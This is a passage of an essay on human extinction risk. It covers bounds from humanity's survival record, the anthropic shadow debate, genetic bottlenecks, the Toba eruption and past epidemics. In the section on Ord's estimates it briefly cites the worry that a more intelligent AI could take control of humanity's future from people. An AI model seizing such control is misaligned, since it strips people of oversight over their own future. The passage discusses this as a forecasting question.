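| Older fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.4% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.2% |
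| First members of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |

The choice of starting point is another reference class problem. The two-million-year record shows that at least one species of *Homo* was always alive, but several species, including *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*, died out during that time. A genus can therefore survive much longer than any species in it. The first two rows are probably more relevant to whether *Homo sapiens* will die out.

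These bounds also don't give the probability that the true extinction rate is low. At the ten-to-one bound, humanity's survival so far is ten times as likely if the rate is negligible as if it equals the bound. Someone whose other evidence favoured the higher rate by a hundred to one would still favour it by ten to one after taking that survival into account.

The median superforecaster in 2022 gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Over the same 78 years, the near-certain bound for *Homo sapiens*, 1 in 14,000 a year, adds up to just over 0.5%. Even if AI were just one more natural hazard, that bound would allow a higher risk than the superforecasters gave, so it cannot by itself justify their figure. The ten-to-one bound adds up to only 0.09%. The superforecasters' estimate for AI alone is about four times that, so they evidently did not treat AI as typical of the hazards that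 humans have survived.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Only survivors can examine the record of human survival, and this observation selection effect could undermine the record as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, raised this objection to the argument that cosmic disasters must be rare because the Earth is still here. To avoid the selection effect, they used the ages of planets as evidence instead. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough to produce observers before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

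Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the objection to asteroids and volcanoes. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability P of occurring during some past period, and humans have a probability Q of surviving it. Among worlds where humans are still alive at the end, the proportion with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, survivors would find a frequency of 1 in 11, and the true chance of a catastrophe is 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the region of possible disasters that no survivor could find in the past.

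They think the shadow matters most for hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about the stars near the Sun, which does not depend on the Earth having escaped such a collision.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this effect could distort their own bound. They assumed that early humans still had to reach "observerhood", the ability to collect and analyse data on their own survival. They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, given that humans had reached observerhood before dying out. They tried four models of how long this might take:

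- A single chance event, such as a mutation that made complex language possible, is equally likely to happen in any year.
- A single chance event becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Several chance events have to happen in sequence.
- Observers appear after a fixed time, and never earlier.

In the first model the selection effect is small. Even if observers would normally take billions of years to appear, the million-to-one bound rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the ten-to-one bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000. The effect is small because a high extinction rate leaves very little time for observers to appear. If human-like species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that produced scientists would have done so unusually fast, and those scientists would find that their species was only about 1,000 years old. Human scientists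 find a far longer record. The second and third models give much the same result, though with a larger bias, unless their parameters make early observers almost impossible.

With a fixed waiting time, observers always need τ years to appear, and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)). When τ is close to 200,000 years, the exponent is close to zero for any plausible μ, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 fits the record about as well as a rate of 1 in a million. The record no longer bounds μ, because scientists could not have appeared early and found a short record.

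Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would survive the required 200,000 years with probability e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who explains the human record by luck on that scale should also allow for a species lucky enough to develop science within 10,000 years, which is impossible under the fixed-time model. Versions of the second and third models that come close to a fixed wait have a similar problem. To make a 200,000-year record unsurprising at the million-to-one bound, they need such extreme parameters that the chance of observers within 10,000 years falls below one in a trillion.

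The paper also cites archaeology. Art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but they appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. If some communities reached this stage more than 100,000 years before others, the timetable was probably not rigid. This evidence is only suggestive, since making ornaments is a much earlier step than dating fossils. Climate may also explain part of the wait. Ord mentioned to Wiblin and colleagues that farming began around the end of the last glacial period, about 12,000 years ago, and that the warming seems to have helped make civilisation possible. Waiting for the right climate would be less random than waiting for a mutation, but the timing would not have to be as exact as the fixed-time model requires.

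### Later replies to the anthropic shadow

Some later writers argue that the record needs no correction. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently green. Inhabitants who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But once they have counted the catastrophes, they can learn nothing more about the rate from the colour of the sky. A blue sky makes it more likely that they were lucky, but also that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly.

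Defenders of the anthropic shadow could answer that people can see a green sky but cannot observe their own extinction. Crisford replies with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player who knows these odds but cannot tell the guns apart picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, it would not matter which one the player used for a second round. But a player who keeps the same gun survives both rounds in about half of all games, while one who switches survives both in about one game in 1,000. Crisford finds that the shadow argument holds only if many planets have observers and people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. He sees no good reason for such a narrow reference class.

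Thomas (2024) reaches the same conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* by imagining a Martian called Jill who studies the Earth. Her existence does not depend on what happens there, so she can treat the Earth's long survival as ordinary evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything relevant that Jill knows and differs only in knowing that he is Jack, which Thomas argues gives him no evidence about volcanoes.

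The 5.5-fold discrepancy is real, but Thomas thinks it misleads people because it leaves out half of the evidence. Suppose a planet has gone through eleven periods with one eruption, which its inhabitants had a 10% chance of surviving. The whole record, including their survival, is about 72 times as probable if the true chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 11 as it is if the chance is 1 in 2, the figure that Ćirković and colleagues' example might suggest. The 10% chance of survival multiplies both probabilities, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

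Thomas applies the same reasoning to the 2019 bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction takes it for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, but that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The probability of everything humans know about the matter, which is that they have survived for t years and have become observers by now, is

F(t) × e^(−μt),

where F(t) is the probability that observers appear within t years if the species lasts that long. F(t) doesn't contain μ, so it cancels when one extinction rate is compared with another. The original bound then holds even if the waiting time is fixed.

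The general rules for reasoning from one's own existence are still disputed. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) describe one rule that favours theories with more observers in them and another that treats each person as a random draw from a population. Under the second rule, the answer can depend on who belongs to that population. They propose a third approach and argue that it makes the choice of population substantively irrelevant as long as the population is large enough. Thomas admits that his argument relies on a contested principle about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he avoids relying on any such theory, but that some of them, if true, would challenge parts of his work.

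Still, the dispute makes little practical difference to the bound, which needs no correction if Thomas is right. If he is wrong, the correction is less than a factor of two in the single-event model, and becomes large only if early observers were almost impossible.

### Checks against other species and known hazards

Humans can study other species whether or not they died out, so those species' lifespans provide a check that depends much less on humans having been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report estimates for mammals that range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The highest is about 1 in 560,000 a year, far below the bounds from the 200,000-year record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after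 a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These lifespans imply an extinction rate of very roughly one in a million a year. Hominins seem to have died out faster than typical mammals, and humans probably caused some of the hominin extinctions.

The paper also compares these bounds with the rates of known natural hazards. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions, about one every 30 million years. The only hazard whose rate exceeds either bound is volcanic eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, which one recent estimate puts at one every 17,000 years. This is close to the near-certain bound of 1 in 14,000 and well above the ten-to-one bound, but it would contradict them only if such eruptions usually killed everyone.

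None of these checks is conclusive alone. Other species had different diets, ranges and population sizes, and geologists' estimates for the same eruptions differ by a factor of more than 60. But all the checks suggest that natural extinction is rare, and most do not rely on the human survival record, so the bound does not seem to be an artefact of survivorship.

### Why the bound does not cover new hazards

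A more serious limit, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state, is that the bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. If the rate has varied, the formula still limits the average rate over the whole period, but a very dangerous final century would hardly change an average over 2,000 centuries.

Applying the formula to nuclear weapons shows how much difference this makes. Humans have lived with them for about 81 years. At the ten-to-one standard, the highest rate compatible with that record is

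μ = ln(10) / 81 ≈ 0.028,

or nearly 3% a year. The full 200,000-year record cannot lower this figure, because nobody could have died in a nuclear war for the first 199,900 years or so. A constant rate of 3% a year would give humanity about a 5% chance of surviving a century, so the bound rules out only an extraordinary level of danger.

The record for AI is even shorter. If capable AI agents have existed for three years, the ten-to-one standard rules out only yearly extinction risks above about 54%, and the million-to-one standard rules out only those above 99%. Nobody in the forecasting debate puts the yearly risk above either figure. Three years of survival is also weak evidence about later systems, because the AI of 2070 may be as different from today's as nuclear weapons were from gunpowder.

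A short record does not show that a technology is dangerous, either. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) describes a formula that engineers use to estimate the chance of a failure that has never happened. After n periods without a failure, the estimate is 1/(3n) per period. This gives about 2 in a million a year for a hazard that humans have survived for 200,000 years, and about 0.4% a year for nuclear weapons after 77 years. It would give 11% a year for any three-year-old technology, however harmless. That estimate is high only because there has been so little time to observe a failure. Forecasters therefore need evidence other than the length of the record to judge whether AI is dangerous.

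Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they argue for this separately. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If even 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been more than four times the near-certain bound. Kennedy's odds were an impression and the 0.1% is an assumption, so the calculation shows only that a new hazard could easily exceed the natural rate.

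Baum thinks the record is also a poor guide to natural hazards, because modern civilisation has changed how vulnerable people are to them. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and its global form is much younger, so most of the 200,000 years are not evidence of whether it would survive a large eruption. This is a strong objection to using the record to estimate the risk of collapse, but the bound is still a useful test for estimates of extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the two-million-year record applies.

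### Ord's contrast between natural and human-made risks

Ord builds on this difference in *The Precipice* (2020). He told Wiblin and colleagues that total natural risk can't be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 a century. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, roughly a thousand times as high.

The second figure is not based on the survival record. Ord gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity will fail to remain in charge of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. Humans, unlike orangutans, control their own future because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate and work together, and Ord worries that a more intelligent AI could take that control from them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*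 quotes his warning that his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude and are neither objective nor precise.

Ord's 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but only his figure includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Both estimates, along with a natural risk of 1 in 10,000, are consistent with the survival record. The record lets people lower their initial estimates of the danger from asteroids or volcanoes, but they have no comparable reason to lower their estimates for AI. As Ord explained in the interview, the record does not show that human-made risks are high.

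He allowed that the record might be a little reassuring about new dangers. Humans could have lasted this long because natural hazards rarely struck or because people were good at surviving them, and only the second would help against AI. The bound cannot separate the two, because it limits only their combined effect. Asteroids of 5 kilometres or more arrive every 6 million years, so there was only about a 3% chance of an impact in the last 200,000 years. Human survival over that time is therefore almost no evidence of whether people could live through one.

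Large eruptions may have been a better test. If they happen every 17,000 years, humans have probably lived through about 12. If each had the same chance q of killing everyone, the probability of surviving all 12 is (1 − q)^12. This falls to one in ten when q is about 17%, so such eruptions are probably not much deadlier than that. But an older estimate puts them 1.1 million years apart, in which case humans may have faced only one, the eruption of Toba about 74,000 years ago.

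Ord also noted that humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years. For most of that time, they survived without the worldwide dispersal that many forecasters cite, and in far smaller numbers than today.

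## Genetic evidence of past population bottlenecks

The DNA of living people holds a rough record of how small early human populations were. Some geneticists think it shows that human ancestors once nearly died out. If they are right, that episode would be the closest thing to a test of whether the species could recover from a few thousand survivors.

### How genomes reveal past population sizes

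People inherit two copies of most of their DNA, one from each parent. The two copies of any stretch eventually trace back to a single ancestor, which geneticists call coalescence. Copies coalesce more recently in a small population because its members share more recent ancestors. A population of N people who mate at random carries 2N copies of each stretch, so any two copies have a 1 in 2N chance of descending from the same copy one generation earlier, and they coalesce an average of 2N generations back.

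Mutations provide a clock. If each letter of DNA has a chance μ of mutating per generation, differences build up along both lines of descent, and the expected share of letters that differ is

2 × 2N × μ = 4Nμ.

*Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* reports about 0.8 differences per 1,000 DNA letters between the two copies of the genome in ancient southern Africans. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure shared by all modern humans* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) uses a mutation rate of 1.25 in 100 million per letter per generation for some of its simulations. At that rate, the effective population size (N) is about 0.0008 / (4 × 0.0000000125) = 16,000.

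This is an average over a very long time, but geneticists can also estimate how N changed, because different stretches of the genome coalesced at different times. If an unusually large share of them coalesced in one period, N was probably small then.

The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. Real populations are usually larger than Ne, mainly because some individuals have many more offspring than others, as Waples (2024) explains in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*. In a stable population of N adults, Ne is roughly 4N / (V + 2), where V is the variance in the number of offspring. If families differ in size only by chance, V is about 2 and Ne is about N. If V is 6, Ne is about half of N.

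*Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock using demographic, pedigree, and genomic measures* gives an average ratio of effective to total population size of about one-tenth across wild species, and a median of 3% for livestock breeds. Nobody knows the ratio for early humans, so an effective size of 1,280 could mean about 2,600 people at a ratio of one-half or 12,800 at one-tenth.

The anthropologist John Hawks (2026) adds that these methods really measure inbreeding. If a population splits into groups that rarely interbreed, copies from different groups can coalesce only before the split, so the population looks larger than it was. When the groups merge again, a geneticist who assumes that mating was always random will infer a fall in numbers that never happened.

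### The proposed crash 930,000 years ago

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) make the most dramatic claim, in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*. They analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people with a new method, FitCoal. At each position where people's DNA differs, they counted how many of the sampled copies carried the newer variant, then tallied how many positions had a count of one, how many had a count of two, and so on. Each population history has its own expected tally, and FitCoal searches for the history whose expected tally best matches the observed one.

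In the best match, the population had about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens* existed. Zimmer (2023) reports in the New York Times that the population was about 98,000 before the crash, so almost 99% of it disappeared. The researchers attribute the crash to a colder and drier climate. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Early Ancestral Bottleneck Could've Spelled the End for Modern Humans* (2023) suggests that a milder climate and the control of fire could explain the later recovery.

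The length of the bottleneck matters as much as its depth. After t generations at effective size N, a population keeps a fraction (1 − 1/(2N))^t of its original diversity, ignoring new mutations. At 24 years per generation, a population of 1,280 would keep only about 15% after 117,000 years, or 4,875 generations. If the same crash had lasted ten generations, the population would have kept 99.6%. Long periods of small numbers therefore leave a much clearer trace in genomes than short disasters do, and geneticists could easily miss a near-extinction that ended within a few centuries.

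The fossil evidence for the claim is mixed. Few human fossils survive in Africa from 950,000 to 650,000 years ago, as expected if the population was tiny. But Nick Ashton, an archaeologist at the British Museum, told Zimmer that sites in Africa and Eurasia from this period suggest the crash affected only a limited population. Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum, who reviewed the study, makes a similar point in Ashworth's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*. He would expect a severe global change in climate to leave gaps in the record everywhere.

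The statistical objections are more serious. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact*, noticed that the crash appeared in the DNA of Africans but not of other people. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should appear in the DNA of both groups. The three then found a smoother history, with no sudden crash, that would predict nearly the same tally. When they simulated genomes from that history, two other methods recovered the population sizes fairly well, while FitCoal produced a severe bottleneck that was not in the simulation.

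*Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

Members of the original team replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They used ten billion simulations to check the tallies predicted by FitCoal and by mushi, the program their critics had used to find the smooth history. FitCoal matched the simulations in 194 of 215 categories and mushi was much less accurate, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). When the team simulated genomes from a population that had gone through a bottleneck, FitCoal detected it and mushi did not. The team also found no significant difference between the bottlenecks in African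 and non-African populations, which would remove the puzzle that Deng and colleagues started from.

Errors in mushi matter if they made the smooth history look like a better match than it was. But the critics' main complaint is that FitCoal also finds bottlenecks where there are none, and a test on genomes with a real bottleneck cannot rule that out. The original study also gave no measure of statistical uncertainty, and Deng and colleagues report that attempts to reproduce the result with other methods have failed, so the fall to 1,280 is still unproven.

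A smaller decline is more plausible. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) estimated that the effective population size fell from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago, which would not have brought our ancestors close to extinction.

Humans may also descend from more than one ancient population. Cousins and colleagues analysed 26 genomes, each from a different population, with a method that allows for an ancient split. In their best-fitting model, two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, with one contributing roughly 80% of the ancestry of everyone alive. That population went through a severe bottleneck just after the split, and models without the bottleneck fit the data much less well. The other population had an average effective size of about 39,000 during the separation. If this model is right, the second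 population was doing well when the first shrank, so the species' ancestors as a whole were in much less danger. Hawks notes that several recent studies using different methods reach a broadly similar history, though he doubts that models can recover the details of events so long ago.

### The Toba eruption

A more famous near-extinction story concerns *Homo sapiens*. About 74,000 years ago the volcano Toba, in Sumatra, produced probably the largest eruption humans have ever witnessed, roughly a thousand times the size of Mount Pinatubo's in 1991. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose linked it to signs in human DNA of a small population that later expanded. He and others proposed that sulphur from Toba dimmed the Sun and caused a "volcanic winter" that few people survived.

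Archaeologists have found evidence against this in India, where Toba left thick ash in some places. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* that people lived in the region before and after the eruption.

The climate in Africa, where most humans lived, seems to have changed little after the Toba eruption. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. A dark layer and a light layer form there each year, and one dark layer contains glass from Toba. The layers above it show a drought that lasted less than two years. The researchers' best estimate is that the region cooled by at most about 0.5°C, which was within its normal variation over the surrounding 450 years.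 They conclude that Toba is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa, but they don't extend this conclusion to places under thick ash, such as parts of India.

Evidence from one lake cannot establish what happened worldwide. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* describes a volcanic winter as likely and a human bottleneck as possible, but notes that researchers still dispute the size and length of the climate effect. Estimates of how much sulphur Toba released differ by a factor of 90.

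A small group leaving Africa explains the genetic evidence better than a worldwide disaster does. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population throughout most of modern-human demographic history* finds that effective population sizes fell by very different amounts between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. The Khoisan of southern Africa fell to 74% of their earlier peak, the Yoruba of West Africa to 31%, Europeans to 9% and Asians to 8%. A worldwide disaster should have reduced the Khoisan's effective population size much more. The descendants of a small group that left Africa would carry only part of the diversity of the people who stayed behind, so their effective population size would be lower even if no one had died in a disaster.

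In *Resequencing data provide no evidence for a human bottleneck in Africa*, Sjödin, Sjöstrand and colleagues (2012) tested another proposed population crash, between 190,000 and 130,000 years ago, and found no evidence of it.

If the Toba eruption did little harm in Africa, it is also a poor test of human resilience. People there would have survived because the disaster was mild where they lived, so their survival would not be evidence of how they would have coped with a severe one.

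### Whether a few thousand people could recover

Small founding groups are better evidence of recovery, because geneticists agree that they existed. *Resolving out of Africa event for Papua New Guinean population using neural network* estimates founding effective sizes of 3,512 for Europeans, 1,771 for East Asians and 674 for Papua New Guineans, who now number in the millions. More recently, the founders of the Ashkenazi Jews had an effective size of about 1,563 for some 20 generations, beginning about 1,000 years ago. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews show that the Ashkenazi founder event pre-dated the 14th century* describes an exponential expansion afterwards.

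Neither medieval Jews nor the founding groups that left Africa were survivors of a global disaster. Medieval Jews lived among much larger populations, whose markets and farms a few thousand people could not have maintained alone. The founding groups had to feed themselves, but any that failed left no descendants to sequence, so the known cases are all successes.

In conservation biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest one likely to survive for a chosen period. Its size varies by species and depends on the length of the period and how much risk is acceptable. A traditional rule of thumb is that a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variation to adapt in the long term. If the effective size is a tenth of the head count, an effective size of 500 corresponds to 5,000 people, which is also the threshold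 below which humanity was considered extinct in the 2022 tournament.

A group below that threshold is not doomed. With an effective size of 500, it loses 1/(2 × 500), or 0.1%, of its diversity per generation. If it then grows by 10% per generation, the losses shrink each time, and their total never exceeds about

0.1% × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 1.1%.

A population that stays at 500 for 100 generations loses nearly 10% of its genetic diversity. Genetics alone would therefore be a minor problem for several thousand survivors whose population could grow.

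Bad luck is a greater danger to small populations than inbreeding. *Effective/census population size ratio estimation* lists failed breeding seasons and environmental catastrophes among the threats, and a single bad winter can wipe out a group that inbreeding would have taken centuries to harm. It also matters whether the survivors can reach one another. Five thousand people in one valley are a viable population, but if they are split into a hundred isolated bands of 50, each band has to survive on its own. If each band had a 90% chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. That calculation would not apply to something that affected every band at once, such as a long global winter.

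A threshold of 5,000 survivors is too high as a biological boundary, since a smaller group could sometimes recover, but it is still a sensible stand-in for extinction in a forecast. A disaster that left fewer than 5,000 of eight billion people alive would have killed all but one in 1.6 million, and it would be unlikely to stop just short of killing everyone. The threshold matters much only to forecasters who expect disasters to leave a few hundred or a few thousand people.

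### Toughness, luck and the end of the danger

If Hu and colleagues are right that human ancestors spent 117,000 years at an effective population size of 1,280, small groups of early humans would seem very durable. The same ten-to-one standard that gives a bound of 1 in 87,000 a year for *Homo sapiens* would rule out a yearly extinction rate above about 1 in 51,000 for a population of that size.

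The survivors could also have been lucky, and geneticists can sequence only living people, who all descend from survivors. If 20 separate populations had entered the cold period, each with a 5% chance of surviving it, the chance that at least one survived would have been 64%. Its descendants would find a bottleneck in their DNA and might conclude that their ancestors were tough, even though each population had a 95% chance of dying out. Ziqian Hao, who co-wrote the study, described a similar scenario to Zimmer. Most apes have 24 pairs of chromosomes and humans have 23, and Hao thinks that every human population with 24 pairs died out while one small, isolated population with 23 survived.

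Ancient DNA provides a few of the missing cases. Hawks reports that the ancestors of the Neanderthals and Denisovans, two groups of humans, were highly inbred, which suggests small populations. They lasted that way for hundreds of thousands of years, so small numbers were not quickly fatal, but both groups eventually went extinct.

People today also differ from early humans in ways that could make them either less or more likely to survive a similar loss. Early humans were foragers who needed no power grid or imported fertiliser, and a few thousand of them knew how to live off their land. A few thousand people from modern cities might not be able to do the same, even with salvaged books and tools. But a loss of 98.7% today would leave more than 100 million people, spread across every inhabited continent, many of them already growing their own food. A disaster would have to kill all but about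 one in six million people to reduce today's eight billion to 1,280.

The small populations that grew again did so after whatever had kept them small ended. The climate improved, or migrants reached land with room for more people. The Owens pupfish, the subject of *Rescued from extinction in two buckets*, needed people to carry it away from danger. This evidence supports the view that a few thousand people could recover once the cause of a disaster has stopped, but it gives much less reason to expect recovery from a cause that keeps killing. If 5,000 survivors grew by 1% a year, they would reach a million in about 530 years. If the same hazard, or an enemy, killed an extra 2% of them each year, they would fall to 50 in about 460 years.

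## The historical and biological record of epidemics

Epidemics follow people more closely than other natural hazards do, because people carry disease with them when they travel. An eruption, by contrast, does most of its damage near the volcano. Three episodes were especially severe tests of how well humanity's numbers and dispersal protect it: the Black Death of the fourteenth century, the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas after 1492, and the influenza of 1918.

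### The Black Death

Plague reached Europe in 1347 and had crossed most of it by 1352. Few governments then counted their people or their dead, so historians work from tax lists, rent rolls and church records. Saloni Dattani, a global health researcher, compares the resulting estimates. Three economists estimated that 38.75% of Western Europe's population died. For Europe, the historians John Aberth and Ole Benedictow put the share at 51–58% and above 60%, respectively. All the sources have biases. For example, English records of new parish priests suggest that 40–73% of their predecessors died, but priests visited the sick, and some may have fled or resigned.

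Most of the detailed records also describe towns, although at least three-quarters of the people in every European region lived in the countryside. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, looked for evidence of rural deaths in pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands. If half the farm workers in a region had died, grain fields should have shrunk and forest grown back. Cereal pollen did fall sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but it held steady or rose in much of central and eastern Europe, Ireland and Iberia. Pollen cannot show how many people died, and the team had too few sites in England and the Low Countries to include them. The results therefore do not contradict the high English estimates, but they are a good reason not to apply them to the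 whole continent.

Trade explains some of the pattern that Izdebski and colleagues found, but differences in population density do not. Ships carrying grain from the Black Sea brought plague to Italian ports, while north-western Italy, which did not depend on that grain, had little plague. Dattani lists Greenland, Iceland and Finland, which had small communities and little contact with the rest of Europe, as places that probably escaped. Iceland escaped only until 1402, when plague arrived and killed a large share of the population.

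The risk of death also varied among individuals. *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* reports that skeletons from a London plague cemetery suggest older adults and people already in poor health were more likely to die. *A Heavy Issue* finds that smaller and lighter Londoners were at greater risk, though it notes that plague pits also hold more healthy people than this pattern would predict.

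It is less clear whether some people had inherited protection against the plague. One team compared ancient DNA from London and Denmark and argued that some immune gene variants had become more or less common too quickly for chance to explain. Barton, Santander and colleagues (2023) reject that conclusion on statistical grounds in *Insufficient evidence for natural selection associated with the Black Death*. The original team defends it in *Reply to Barton et al*, partly because one variant affects how well human immune cells restrict the plague bacterium in the laboratory. *Genetic history of Cambridgeshire before and after the Black Death* found no change in the diversity of an important group of immune genes, even though 30–65% of people had died. Any protective effect of inherited resistance was probably modest.

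### The collapse of Indigenous American populations

The worst proportional loss of population across a whole hemisphere came in the Americas after 1492. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) uses 119 published regional estimates to calculate that 60.5 million people lived there before Europeans arrived, and that the population had fallen by 90% a century later. The middle half of its results runs from 44.8 to 78.2 million for the starting population and from 87% to 92% for the loss. No count of the whole Americas exists from before contact, so both figures rest on later counts and on assumptions about household size, tribute payments and land. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) gives a wider range of 75–95% for the decline and reports estimates of the starting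 population from 10 million to 120 million.

The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* calls the deaths it describes the largest human mortality event relative to the world's population at the time. But they were spread over about a century, so they would not have counted as a catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, which required the deaths to occur within five years.

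Researchers disagree about how much of the collapse of Indigenous American populations was due to disease. Collen and colleagues describe two explanations. The "Virgin Soil" hypothesis is that Indigenous Americans were unusually vulnerable because their ancestors had never been exposed to the diseases Europeans carried. The "Black Legend" hypothesis is that disease was one cause among several, along with war, killings, famine, forced movement and falling birth rates. Eyewitness accounts of epidemics support the first, and in some places the evidence is strong. For example, a smallpox outbreak killed 70% of one community on the north-west coast. But smallpox also killed about 30% of the Europeans who caught it, even after thousands of years of exposure, so inherited immunity cannot fully explain the difference in death rates.

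Mexico shows how the causes could combine. In *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) attribute 5–8 million deaths to the smallpox epidemic of 1519–20 and another 7–17 million to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. They think the later two were native fevers carried by rodents, and tree rings show that extreme drought made them worse. Collen and colleagues instead mention evidence for a native strain of *Salmonella*. Under either account, imported disease did not cause all the deaths.

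A fall of 90% in a century is an average net loss of about 2.3% a year. At that rate, the remaining six million people would have dropped below 5,000 in about another 300 years. But in Mexico the population began to grow again in the seventeenth century, though some peoples elsewhere disappeared entirely. The episode is therefore good evidence that a widespread population can survive a 90% loss, but poor evidence about the effects of disease alone, because conquerors were also taking land, food and labour from the survivors.

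### The 1918 influenza and the islands that closed their borders

The 1918 influenza killed a much smaller share of a much larger population. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, put the death toll at 1–5% of the world's people, and Dattani puts it at 50–100 million. According to the Population Reference Bureau, up to a third of the world's people caught it. If a third did, it killed 3–15% of those infected.

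The 1918 influenza virus spread between countries within months, even without air travel. It was unusually dangerous to young adults, about 6% of whom died. In many places it spared the elderly almost completely, probably because they had been exposed to a similar virus as children. Immunity can therefore protect a large group even when nobody has prepared for the disease, although here it protected people who were mostly past having children.

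In November 1918 the authorities in Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's control, let passengers land from a ship with influenza on board, and about 22% of the population died. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa had heard about the epidemic and quarantined the territory, and no one there is known to have died of influenza. The two populations were culturally and biologically similar, so quarantine is by far the most likely explanation for the difference. Australia's quarantine delayed the epidemic until 1919, and the country's death rate was low by international standards.

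Isolation protected American Samoa completely, but a remote community is not safe once a disease arrives. The Conversation reports that a boy with measles travelled into Yanomami territory in Venezuela in 1968. Within three months the disease had reached 15 villages. Up to 70% of people there fell ill, and 10–18% of those infected died.

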